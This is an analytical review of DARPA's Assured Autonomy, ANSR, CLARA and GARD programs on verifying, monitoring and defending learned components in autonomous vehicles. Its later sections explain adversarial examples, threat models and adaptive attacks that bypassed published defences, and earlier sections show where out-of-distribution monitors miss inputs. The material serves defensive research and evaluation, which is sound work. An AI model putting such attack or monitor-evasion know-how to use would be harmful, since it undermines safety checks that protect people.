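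The results on Boeing's airport images were weaker. Koutsoukos used 23,403 images of aircraft and ground vehicles for training and 5,841 for calibration, and treated people as the unfamiliar category. The test set had 3,249 familiar images and 1,135 with people. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of detection, was about 0.85, meaning the monitor would rate a random image with people as less familiar than a random familiar image about 85 percent of the time. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that limited false alarms to 1 percent of frames would detect only about a fifth of the people. Combining frames would help, but the test used single frames.

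Part of the difficulty is that reconstructing an image blurs fine details, which raises the score even when those details don't matter. Koutsoukos suggested weighting the error by how much each part of the image affects the network's output. That should reduce false alarms from irrelevant scenery, but if the part of the image showing a person has little effect on the output, the monitor will tend to give errors there little weight.

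### The first-phase demonstrations

DARPA tested the teams' tools on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle at the end of the first 18-month phase.

| Platform | Task | Teams | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's small test aircraft and a flight simulator | Follow the centreline and avoid obstacles while taxiing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Went around an obstacle; stopped when the camera feed was noisy or obscured |
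| Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle | Follow a planned path and avoid obstacles | HRL Laboratories, with an Army ground-vehicle centre | Separated ground from obstacles with a verified learned method; improved on a baseline system |
| Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle | Inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Navigated safely from basic guidance; needed less time and energy |

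The aircraft used what the researchers called an "eyes-closed" safety method. The method detects an anomalous input and works out a safe response, which in these tests was either a new route or a stop until taxiing was safe again. Detecting a covered camera is fairly easy because the whole image changes, but detecting a small obstacle in a clear image is much harder. DARPA did not report how many obstacles the method missed.

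HRL's vehicle used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The learned component labelled each point as ground or not ground, and the vehicle treated non-ground points as possible obstacles. This task is easier to specify than naming objects, because the vehicle can avoid a rock or a truck without knowing which it is. *Neural Network Architecture For Small Lidar Processing Networks For Slope Estimation* (Serrano, Nogin and Warren, 2021), an HRL patent application, describes small networks for the same task. Small networks are easier to verify than large ones.

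DARPA stated that HRL's method satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" but did not say which ones, so it is unclear which failures the proof rules out. The proof could, for example, show that the network labels an idealised slope correctly but not cover tall grass. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Way to Safe Autonomy* calls the team's toolkit the Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit. The team also used this toolkit to calculate situations in which the system would misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that they led to unsafe behaviour. This is useful evidence that the toolkit finds real failures, at least in the simulator.

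The underwater demonstration focused more on performance than on safety. The learned component let the vehicle do in one mission what would normally take several, and it reduced the need for people to analyse data. Vanderbilt supplied the tools for designing, training and verifying the component. Neema noted that navigation, sensing and communication are harder under water. A vehicle that cannot reliably contact its operator needs a fallback that does not depend on the operator.

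*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar vehicle, BlueROV2, which follows pipelines along the seafloor and avoids rocks and plants. Hartsell and colleagues built an assurance case for it in 2021 by identifying hazards and reducing each risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Some risk can remain under this standard, unlike under the proof about a recovery set, which rules it out while the proof's conditions hold.

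Neema called the demonstrations significant progress but said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase was to cover more hazards, scale up the tools, and improve the choice of response when something went wrong.

### Collision avoidance in flight

In the second phase, the Collins team moved from taxiing to staying clear of other aircraft, using a learned component from Boeing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network trained by trial and error to steer around one other aircraft and return to its route. Training took about a million simulated encounters, equal to three years of flying, in a simplified two-dimensional world of 20 by 20 kilometres.

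The simplified aircraft was deliberately limited to turning at 3 degrees a second, while the real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208, could turn at 5. Any route that the simplified aircraft can fly should therefore also be possible for the Cessna. The network's commands made the aircraft oscillate, so instead of controlling the Cessna directly, the software produced a route of 20 points, 20 seconds apart, for the existing autopilot to follow. Producing the route took less than 60 milliseconds. This approach also made the network easier to monitor, because other software could check the whole route before the aircraft flew it.

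The network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In these simulations, the other aircraft never changed its plan and the network knew both aircraft's positions perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would handle an unpredictable pilot or a faulty position signal. Osipychev and colleagues considered the failure rate too high for the system to work alone and called for a safety layer. Most failures began with the aircraft so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. A fallback cannot help in those cases either, because the starting state is already outside the recovery set, so the system needs to detect the other aircraft earlier.

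Boeing demonstrated the system on the full-size Cessna near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the safety layer built around it. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The run-time software predicts where both routes and the other aircraft's course will lead, checks whether the aircraft stay far enough apart, and selects a route. The test scenarios included various encounter angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

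Collins and Boeing also analysed the network with Marabou, the solver from the previous section. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Marabou identified a specific situation in which the network was wrong, which could not be found from a success rate of 98 percent alone. Because the system also has a safety layer, it does not have to depend on the solver finding every such situation.

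The network was small enough for this analysis because it received a few numbers about the two aircraft rather than images. Cofer expected certification to begin with simple networks like this one and with functions whose failure has minor consequences. He thought complex vision networks, such as the one that estimated the taxiing aircraft's position from camera images, would remain a problem wherever aviation demands the highest assurance.

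### Results against the goals

There is no known published comparison of the program's results with the goals that Neema proposed in 2017, but some teams reported figures for similar quantities. The collision-avoidance network had eight inputs, such as the speeds of the aircraft and the distance between them, which is fewer than even the first-phase goal for state dimensions. It was the only learned planner in that demonstration, and one is enough to meet only the first-phase goal.

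The final goal for monitoring overhead was 10 percent, relative to the total load on the vehicle's computers. Cai and Koutsoukos found that their detector took about as long to run as the network it monitored, which roughly doubles the computing for that component. The detector could still meet the goal if the network were a small part of the total load.

The largest omission is the number of physical trials. Neither DARPA's account of the first phase nor the paper by Osipychev and colleagues gives the number of live runs, so readers cannot compare the trials with Neema's goal.

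Other documents could fill some of these gaps. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 conference paper by Cofer, Boeing engineers and others on a flight test of the collision-avoidance network. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) cites a final technical report for the Air Force on QUASAR, a project on quantifiable assurance cases. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, workshops, a verification competition and publications, but no measurements.

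### DARPA's appraisal in 2022

In its June 2022 call for ANSR proposals, DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with tools that comprehensively explore a vehicle's behaviour, monitors that detect deviations, recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It said these tools had made it faster to find defects in learned components.

The only available way to repair the defects was still retraining, which is "not guaranteed to eliminate defects" or to help the component cope with new situations. For example, extra training on the runway crossing, where the taxiing network had failed, made the network less successful overall. Changing a network's weights to correct one response can alter many others, whereas a programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting only the faulty lines.

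DARPA also wrote that monitoring and recovery ensure operational safety. The published demonstrations do not support a claim that strong, because they include no failure rates for the complete systems. The claim is more plausible as a description of the architecture, which ensures safety if the monitor detects every dangerous state in time and the fallback always works.

The agency's remaining criticism was that frequent fallback compromises the mission. Suppose a drone has to abandon its survey whenever the fallback takes over, and this happens at random once every two hours on average. It would complete only about 37 percent of its two-hour surveys, even if it always came home safely. A less sensitive monitor would allow more surveys to finish but would also miss more dangerous errors. DARPA blamed the frequent fallbacks on learned components that cope badly with unfamiliar situations,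 so it designed ANSR to improve those components.

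## Combining learning with symbolic reasoning so that systems can be verified

Run-time assurance adds checks around a trained network without changing it, so a brittle network still triggers the fallback too often. In its 2022 call for ANSR, DARPA proposed combining the network with symbolic reasoning (calculation with explicit rules, equations and facts that an engineer can read) during training, so that verification tools can analyse the result.

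Engineers have long written flight software as rules and equations of motion, and they can verify and reuse such parts separately. These methods work poorly with camera images and in unforeseen situations. DARPA's example was Cyc, a database of everyday knowledge that has tens of millions of rules and is still inadequate for many real tasks. Neural networks handle images much better. DARPA hypothesised that they generalise badly because they cannot take in background knowledge and because they treat observations as unrelated, even though the same physical causes often connect them.

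### Training a network together with its shield

DARPA supported the hypothesis with a study by Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. The study concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to act in ways that minimize a penalty. Because a robot can crash while it is still learning, the team's method, REVEL, is meant to keep every version of the software safe, including those that exist only during training.

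Each version is a form of run-time assurance. A neural network f proposes an action. The fallback is a shield g, a short program that divides the possible states into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The recovery set, here called the invariant φ, contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, and the shield provably keeps the system inside it, even in the worst case allowed by a model of the environment. In state s, the software carries out f(s) if that action cannot lead outside φ, and g(s) otherwise.

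As an invented example, suppose an aircraft is x metres from the centreline and must stay within 10. Each step adds the chosen correction to x, plus up to 0.5 metres of drift either way. The shield's correction is −x/2, and φ contains every position within 8 metres of the centreline. From 8 metres, the shield brings the aircraft to between 3.5 and 4.5, so it stays in φ. If the network proposes +1 at x = 6, the aircraft ends up between 6.5 and 7.5 metres, which is still in φ, so the correction is allowed. A correction of +2 could take it to 8.5, outside φ, so the shield replaces it with −3.

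REVEL adds a training loop that improves the shield as well as the network:

1. The loop starts from a safe shield that a person wrote, and a network learns to imitate it.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network. The shield and φ stay fixed, so the combination remains safe whatever the network learns.
3. The software fits a new shield that imitates the improved combination as closely as it can while remaining provably safe, and computes a new φ. Then the loop repeats.

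The verifier examines only linear formulas, which matters because leading tools failed to verify any network from the team's test tasks within half an hour.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. Two standard learning methods without a worst-case guarantee each broke the safety rules on eight of them. One of these methods, though designed for safe learning, averaged 9,906 violations per training run on a pendulum task. REVEL performed about as well as the other method, or better, on seven tasks, and beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four. In a cruise-control task, the car with the fixed shield braked earliest, while REVEL's car closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash.

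Updating REVEL's safety shield took an average of 87 percent of the training time on eight of the tasks. One obstacle-avoidance task took almost nine hours, with little more than one hour spent training the network. The safety guarantee holds only if the environment never behaves worse than the model, which the team wrote by hand for each task. REVEL receives the state directly, so it does not have to interpret camera images.

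The study's final policy still contains the network, only the shield is verified, and the main experiments include no unknown environment. DARPA therefore overstated the result by describing it as a small, verifiable program that stays free of crashes in an unknown environment. The study does show that training can produce a shield that interferes less, which is relevant to DARPA's complaint that fallbacks spoil missions.

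### ANSR's definitions and goals

DARPA's definition of a trustworthy system has three parts. The system must be robust to changes in its surroundings and to deliberate attack. An assurance framework must combine different kinds of evidence to assess safety and risk. The system must also be predictable with respect to a specification and "models of 'fitness'".

DARPA asked for methods that find a hybrid system's "assured region", where the evidence establishes that the system meets its specification, and its "region of no-assurance", where engineers have to estimate the risk. It did not expect anyone to prove the specification for everything the system might do, but the assured region should cover as much as possible of the conditions expected on the mission. Engineers can enlarge this region by changing the system or relaxing the specification.

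For example, a proof might show that a drone stays 5 metres from buildings in winds up to 8 metres a second. Accepting a distance of 3 metres might extend the proof to winds of 10 metres a second. If one flight in ten meets stronger winds, and 300 test flights in such winds passed without a failure, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate in those winds to about 1 percent. The limit over all flights is then about 0.1 percent, provided the drone's model is accurate and strong winds are that rare.

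The test mission is reconnaissance over a dense, busy city. A soldier marks an area on the map, and the drone has to decide where to fly, identify who and what is there, and build a shared picture of friendly, hostile and neutral parties. The drone also carries an "effects payload", which in military usage can mean a weapon, and a person supervises its use. The first phase would test flying and perception separately in simulation, the second would combine them, and the third would move to live exercises. DARPA told bidders to assume a January 2023 start, which would put the live phase between October 2025 and January 2027.

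DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement in performance over existing systems. It projected that those systems would recognise 60 percent of objects, and put their accuracy at recognising activities at 40 percent or less. The goal makes sense as a tenfold cut in errors, from 40 percent to 4 for objects, since accuracy of 60 percent cannot rise tenfold.

The goal for robustness was to lose less than 5 percent of performance when a red team (evaluators who play the adversary) changes the scenario, for instance by altering how people and vehicles move. This goal is weak by itself, because a system whose accuracy drops from 60 to 58 percent meets it but is still wrong 42 percent of the time. The evidence would also come from tests, which would cover only the variations that the red team tried.

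### Published results from ANSR

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the program's tests. It describes HAMERITT, a simulator that the contractor STR and Microsoft built for the program. HAMERITT supplies camera images together with symbolic information, such as zones the drone must not enter at certain times, or the fact that the wanted car has a white garage to its right. A perception program can use the garage to tell that car from others of the same model and colour.

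For an interim evaluation in the first phase, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions over a suburban neighbourhood, with different weather, flight paths and camera noise. The evaluation tested manoeuvre software and perception software separately. The manoeuvre software received the target's true location whenever the target entered the camera's frame, and the perception software received safe flight paths that were sure to pass the targets. The separation makes it easier to tell which part is at fault, but it leaves out the case where a perception error sends the drone the wrong way.

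Keno and colleagues report no performance scores. A limited search found none from later evaluations, so no known public result can be compared with the 5 percent goal. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge ANSR funding in their report on the 2026 verification competition, but the competition doesn't measure how well hybrid systems perform a mission. Vanderbilt ISIS concedes on its project page about the same kind of mission, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, that the claimed advantages of hybrid systems "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

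### CLARA

CLARA extends the idea to systems made of many learned and reasoning parts. DARPA's list of candidates, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*, includes neural networks, reinforcement learning and Bayesian (probabilistic) learning for the learned parts, and logic programs and classical logic for the reasoning parts. A logic program is a set of if-then rules that software can apply automatically. In its answers to bidders, DARPA (2026) confirmed that large language models are allowed, as a kind of neural network.

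CLARA's teams have to build reasoning into how a model is trained and how it reaches its answers. DARPA distinguishes this from "tacking" reasoning onto a learned model, which typically means that a language model sends requests to a separate reasoning program.

Grosof gives DeepProbLog as an existing example. In its best-known demonstration, a network reads two handwritten digits, a rule adds them, and each training example is labelled only with the correct sum. Suppose the network gives the first digit an 80 percent chance of being 3 and a 20 percent chance of being 8, and the second a 90 percent chance of being 5 and a 10 percent chance of being 6. Of these possibilities, only 3 and 5 add up to 8, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent. If 8 is correct, training raises the probabilities the network gives to 3 and 5, although nobody has labelled either digit.

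In CLARA, verifiability means that software can automatically prove each output correct. The proof must also serve as an explanation for people who are not logicians, and no step can expand into more than ten others. Grosof's model for this is a 2015 pilot he worked on that checked compliance with a US banking regulation. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than existing practice and produced about a hundredth as many false alarms. But existing practice was mostly manual, and banking regulations are already written as rules, unlike most of what a drone's camera records.

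This guarantee differs from the proofs about taxiing aircraft, which covered a whole set of states before the aircraft moved. A proof of one answer shows that the answer follows from the rules and data the system had at the time, but not that the next answer will be safe to act on.

A computation is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Probabilities make this difficult. A table giving the probability of every combination of 600 true-or-false statements needs 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. Splitting the statements into 60 groups of ten reduces this to 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries, but is valid only if the groups are independent, or nearly so. One bidder objected that this structure is often unknown in practice, and DARPA replied that learning it is among the program's technical challenges.

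Grosof also suggests letting the software answer "undefined" when a question isn't worth the computation. This limits computing time, but a system could become fast by leaving difficult questions unanswered, so the tractability goal has to be read together with the accuracy goals.

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of technique closely combined | At least 2, with one learned and one reasoning | At least 3, with two learned and one reasoning |
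| Polynomial computing time | For producing answers | For producing answers and for training |
| Correct decisions by the composed system | Better than the state of the art | Better than the state of the art |
| Training data needed for a new task | No goal | Less than the state of the art |

Each team can receive up to $2 million. If work began on the planned date of 22 June 2026, the first phase ends in September 2027 and the second in June 2028, so it is too early for results.

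### Larger models or hybrid systems

In 2022 DARPA argued that industry's trend towards models with hundreds of billions of parameters was unsustainable because they need so much computing power and data. It also considered such models a poor fit for defence, where data and computing power are scarce, surroundings are unfamiliar, and people must be able to audit the system.

The prediction about sustainability has held up poorly. Companies kept scaling up, and large models now interpret images, plan tasks and write software, including software for the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains", and similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July, according to Forecast International. DARPA's point about scarce computing has held up better,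 at least for a small drone that has lost its link to a data centre.

None of this settles the claim about assurance, because a contract is only evidence of demand. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the vehicle containing it behaves correctly or fails safely in unforeseen conditions. They add that formal verification scales badly to large models, so proofs about the model itself probably get harder as models grow.

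Capability still matters for assurance because a better model makes fewer mistakes, so its fallback interrupts fewer missions. Testing alone can be enough where occasional failures are tolerable, so the case for hybrid systems is strongest where failures must be very rare.

DARPA's spending on ANSR shows only that the agency wanted an alternative to ever larger networks, although Forecast International's analyst took it as a sign that confidence in them is unfounded. The alternative's success depends on whether a hybrid system can be as accurate as the best purely learned one on the same task. CLARA's error goal would test this if the teams choose tasks on which large models are strong.

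The two approaches may also be less opposed than DARPA implied in 2022. Zheng and colleagues want large models to draft specifications and interfaces, which other tools would then check. If large models are used this way, improving them would make hybrid systems cheaper to build.

### Connecting symbols to the world

A proof about symbols applies to the world only if the symbols match it. One of Grosof's examples of a built-in safeguard is a rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus. Software can prove that a plan respects the rule for every bus in its records. But if the perception network has labelled a school bus as a truck, the proof doesn't cover that bus, and the software can approve a target too close to it. Similarly, DeepProbLog can misread two digits and then add the misread values correctly.

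The main objection to hybrid systems concerns how to connect network outputs to symbols, and the programs have so far mostly postponed dealing with it. ANSR's first-phase manoeuvre tests assumed perfect perception. When a bidder asked who would make this connection in CLARA, DARPA answered that the teams' techniques "could" address it.

Zheng and colleagues reply that the connection should be explicit and allow for doubt. The network would output an object's position and label, along with its uncertainty, the conditions in which it is reliable, and "unknown" where appropriate. Engineers could then write a contract for the network, for example, that it misses at most one bus in 1,000 in daylight. If the network meets this contract and a proof covers everything after perception, missed buses can cause the system to break the rule in at most one daylight encounter in 1,000. This helps because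 engineers have to measure one error rate instead of testing every plan the system might produce. But the rate still comes from a sample of images, and Zheng and colleagues accept that perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty.

DARPA argues that symbolic reasoning can correct errors in perception. In ANSR's design, the neural network and the symbolic part exchange results until they agree, so knowledge of the scene can override an implausible label. DARPA cites a 2021 system, 3DP3, that used symbolic reasoning to fix a network's errors about the position and orientation of objects, with accuracy 30 to 40 percent above the baseline in several cases. Such corrections work best on errors that contradict the system's background knowledge, such as a car floating above the road. If the network mistakes a bus for a truck, the error would probably go uncorrected, because a truck is also plausible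 there. Background knowledge can also introduce errors. If the system's rules treat school buses as very unlikely on a Sunday, it may override a network that has correctly identified one.

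## Robustness to deception: attack models and GARD's measures

DARPA opened the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program in 2019. It dealt with errors that an attacker causes deliberately, rather than accidental ones. For example, an attacker can alter a school bus so that a network mistakes it for a truck. Despite the word "Guaranteeing" in its name, the program's main measures of success only compare accuracy in tests.

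### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model answer wrongly, although a person would still recognise it correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes an adversarial example as a sample that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants.

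The alteration is often too small for a person to see, but it can also be visible. Examples from Vassilev and colleagues include stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames that mislead a face recognition system.

Random noise is much less harmful than an adversarial change of the same size. Suppose a network adds up evidence from 10,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to one pixel moves the total up or down by one unit. Noise raises the total at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If an attacker makes every change push the same way, the total shifts by 10,000 units, though no pixel has changed more than before. Noise has less than one chance in a billion billion of shifting the total by 1,000 units. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD because an attacker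 can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce.

Distribution shift also differs from an attack in that nobody aims it at the network's weaknesses. At dusk, all the camera's images change, and engineers can measure how much the network's performance drops by testing it on a sample of dusk images. They can't use such a sample to measure the danger from an attacker, who searches for the most harmful change.

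Monitors that look for unfamiliar images may not help much, since an adversarial image can be nearly identical to a familiar one. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them. DARPA accepted detection as part of a defence but excluded methods that only detected attacks.

### What the attacker knows and can change

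A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and can spend. These assumptions are the conditions of the guarantee. DARPA wanted GARD's defences to cover several kinds of attacker:

| Assumption | Kind of attack | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | White-box | Full details of the model, including its weights |
| | Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs |
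| | Blind | Little knowledge of the model and no way to query it |
| Timing | Poisoning | Control over some of the training data |
| | Evasion | Control over inputs while the model is in use |
| Place | Digital | Access to the image after the camera has recorded it |
| | Physical | Access to the objects that the camera sees |

NIST uses the term "evasion" for what DARPA called inference attacks. It also has a gray-box category for attackers who know only part of the model, such as the network's layout but not its weights. It has no separate category for blind attacks. Vassilev and colleagues discuss these under transferability, where an input that deceives one model often deceives another trained for the same task.

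NIST (2026) released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft still classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it now focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. It refers to "SI systems" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. GARD's threat models predate the widespread use of such agents and mainly concern images, sound and video.

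Blind and physical attacks mattered to DARPA because each defeats a common kind of protection. Keeping a model secret doesn't stop a blind attack, which needs no access to the model. Secrecy is also weak protection against black-box attacks, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A defence that protects only the recorded image can't prevent a physical attack, such as putting a sticker on a sign. DARPA also complained that published attacks often assumed unlimited resources, and it required GARD's teams to measure the time and computing their methods used.

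Real attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring. A defence that handles only tiny changes to pixels would not cover these, which is a good reason to test defences in realistic scenarios.

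### Objectives and structure

DARPA described an arms race in which new attacks kept getting past new defences. Researchers were increasingly pessimistic, and some theoretical work suggested that deep networks would always be open to attack. GARD responded with three objectives: a theory of what makes learning systems vulnerable, defences based on general principles, and a way to test defences in realistic scenarios.

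One of GARD's two technical areas covered theory and defences, and DARPA expected to fund several teams in it. In the other, a single team would build the testbed. No organisation could work in both areas, and a government evaluator devised the scenarios and ran the tests. This separated defence from evaluation more clearly than in Assured Autonomy, where the evaluators also had to apply the other teams' results to their vehicles. GARD's defence teams could still comment on the scenarios, and they received ample notice of them.

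Every defence team had to work on still images, using datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Each team also had to choose sound, video or both. One early sound task was to identify which of 20 people with the same language and accent was speaking. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

DARPA planned 48 months of work, with a start in December 2019. The attacks would become stronger as the goals rose:

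| Phase | Conditions added | Image goals (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video goals (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | One sensor | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | Several sensors, black-box attacks, combined attacks | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | Several kinds of sensor, white-box attacks, defences that adapt | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

A team had to exceed these figures. DFOM stands for Defense Figure of Merit, and DIBD for Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense.

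### How the two measures work

Both measures compare accuracies on the same task. N is the accuracy of an undefended network when nobody attacks it, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, called the baseline, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence. Then

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. DIBD compares the accuracy it recovers with what the baseline recovers.

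DARPA's example of a baseline was the "Madry defense", which uses adversarial training: it trains a network on altered inputs with their correct labels. It works against any attack that keeps its changes within a set size. In 2019 DARPA considered it powerful but slow to train, and noted that it gave no protection against other kinds of changes.

Suppose N is 90 percent, P is 10, B is 40 and M is 55. The attack lowers the network's accuracy by 80 points. The new defence recovers 45 of those points and the baseline recovers 30, so DFOM is 45/80, or 0.56, and DIBD is 45/30, or 1.5. The new defence meets both image goals for the first phase (0.3 and 1.3) but misses both for the second (0.7 and 2). Its accuracy under attack would have to be just over 49 percent to meet the first-phase goals and above 70 percent to meet the second.

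DARPA also listed N − M, the accuracy still missing after the defence, but warned that this figure can look good when both the attack and the defence are weak. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90 to 85 percent, and a useless defence lowers it further to 84, N − M is 6 points, compared with 35 in the example above. DFOM is (84 − 85)/(90 − 85), or −0.2, and the negative value shows that the defence is useless.

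Neither measure includes the defended network's accuracy on unaltered inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues note is usually lowered by adversarial training. A defence that cut this accuracy from 90 to 60 percent could still have a DFOM of 0.56, although users would notice the loss every day and might rarely face an attack. The omission matters less at the final goal, a DFOM of 0.95, which would mean 86 percent accuracy under attack in the example. Accuracy without an attack should be at least as high, because an attacker can always leave an image alone.

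The scores also vary with the sample of inputs, so DARPA wanted the target values to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. Taken literally, this means that only a tenth of the samples have to reach the goal, though DARPA may have meant nine-tenths. For example, if DFOM followed a bell curve across samples, with an average of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the defence would score 0.69 on the literal reading, just short of the second-phase goal, and 0.43 on the stricter one.

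### The ceiling on DIBD

If a defence can at best restore the network's pre-attack accuracy, M can't exceed N, and DIBD can't exceed (N − P)/(B − P), which is 80/30, or 2.67, in the example. A DIBD of 3 would require 100 percent accuracy under attack from a network that is only 90 percent accurate without one. The new defence might exceed N by using a better network, but that improvement would have little to do with resisting attacks.

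The highest possible DIBD is 1 divided by the share of the loss that the baseline recovers. The final image goal, a DIBD above 3, therefore cannot be met when the baseline recovers a third or more of the loss. This is most likely for small changes of the kind the baseline was trained to resist.

The ceiling varies greatly with the baseline. In this table, N is 90 percent and P is 10 percent throughout:

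| Baseline's accuracy under attack | Share of the loss it recovers | Highest possible DIBD | DIBD of a defence with 55% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 0.6% | 160 | 90 |
| 18% | 10% | 10 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 37.5% | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 62.5% | 1.6 | 0.9 |

DARPA considered DIBD the more relevant measure for comparing results across scenarios, because using the same baseline accounts for how hard each scenario is to defend. However, a high DIBD may reflect a poor baseline more than a good defence. In the table, a perfect defence scores 160 where the baseline is nearly useless and 1.6 where it works well.

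The final DIBD goal of 100 for sound and video is possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1 percent of the loss. Suppose an attack spoils the network's answers on 800 of 1,000 recordings and the new defence recovers 761 of them, for a DFOM of just over 0.95. If the baseline recovers seven, DIBD is 109 and the defence passes; with eight, DIBD is 95 and it fails. DARPA had found far less published work on sound and video than on images, and it probably expected a baseline from image research to do almost nothing for them.

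The two goals may also have been alternatives, since DARPA wrote that it expressed them using "the DFOM or DIBD metrics". If reaching either was enough, the ceiling would matter less, because a defence could pass on DFOM alone. But a very weak defence could also pass on DIBD alone. If the baseline accuracy is 10.5 percent, a defence with 12 percent accuracy has a DIBD of 4, which is above the final image goal even though the defence is wrong 88 percent of the time. DARPA intended to judge the scores alongside other measures, including the computation required and the kinds of error, which should have prevented such a result from counting as a success.

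### Whether the design supports the word "guaranteeing"

Even a perfect DFOM would only record test results, and the value of those results would depend on the attacks used. DARPA relied exclusively on published attacks, and its teams could not develop new ones for their research. The testbed team was to add new attacks as other researchers published them, and could adapt them to the scenarios.

If a defence withstands 60 published attacks, the 3/n rule implies that fewer than about 5 percent of all attacks would succeed, but only if those 60 were a random sample. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker who studies the defence first and designs an attack to defeat it.

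Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have often published defences tested against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them. In one study they cite, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 existing defences with attacks adapted to each. If an adaptive attack lowered the new defence in the example from 55 to 20 percent accuracy while the baseline stayed at 40, the defence would go from better than the baseline to much worse. Its DFOM would fall from 0.56 to 0.13 and its DIBD from 1.5 to 0.33.

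DARPA's rule still allowed some adaptive attacks. In the white-box attacks planned for the third phase, the testbed team could target a particular defence with a published method. However, some defences might fail only against a method not yet invented, and the people who knew a defence best were not supposed to invent one. The rule could also leave no attacks to test against. DARPA noted in 2019 that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems, and promised to negotiate changes to a team's work if published attacks ran short.

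Military systems and datasets were also out of scope. A good score on public photographs is evidence about the tested networks and those photographs. A military user would have different images (a distribution shift) and would probably face a more determined attacker.

DARPA called GARD basic research, and the design is much easier to justify on those terms. Public data and published attacks let outside researchers repeat the tests, whereas results on military systems might have stayed secret. If every team faces the same attacks, their scores are comparable. The rule also kept funding on defences, where DARPA thought the field was behind. A defence built in the first year would later face attacks that did not exist when its designers finished it. This is a fair test of whether it works beyond the attacks they had in mind, though these attacks are easier to withstand than one designed specifically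 to break it.

The word "guaranteeing" fits only the theoretical work. DARPA asked the theoretical teams for algorithms with performance bounds that depend explicitly on the threat scenario and the available resources. A proved bound would be a guarantee, and certified robustness already provides one for changes of limited size. But DFOM and DIBD don't measure how much anyone has proved, so a program could meet all its numerical goals without proving any bounds.

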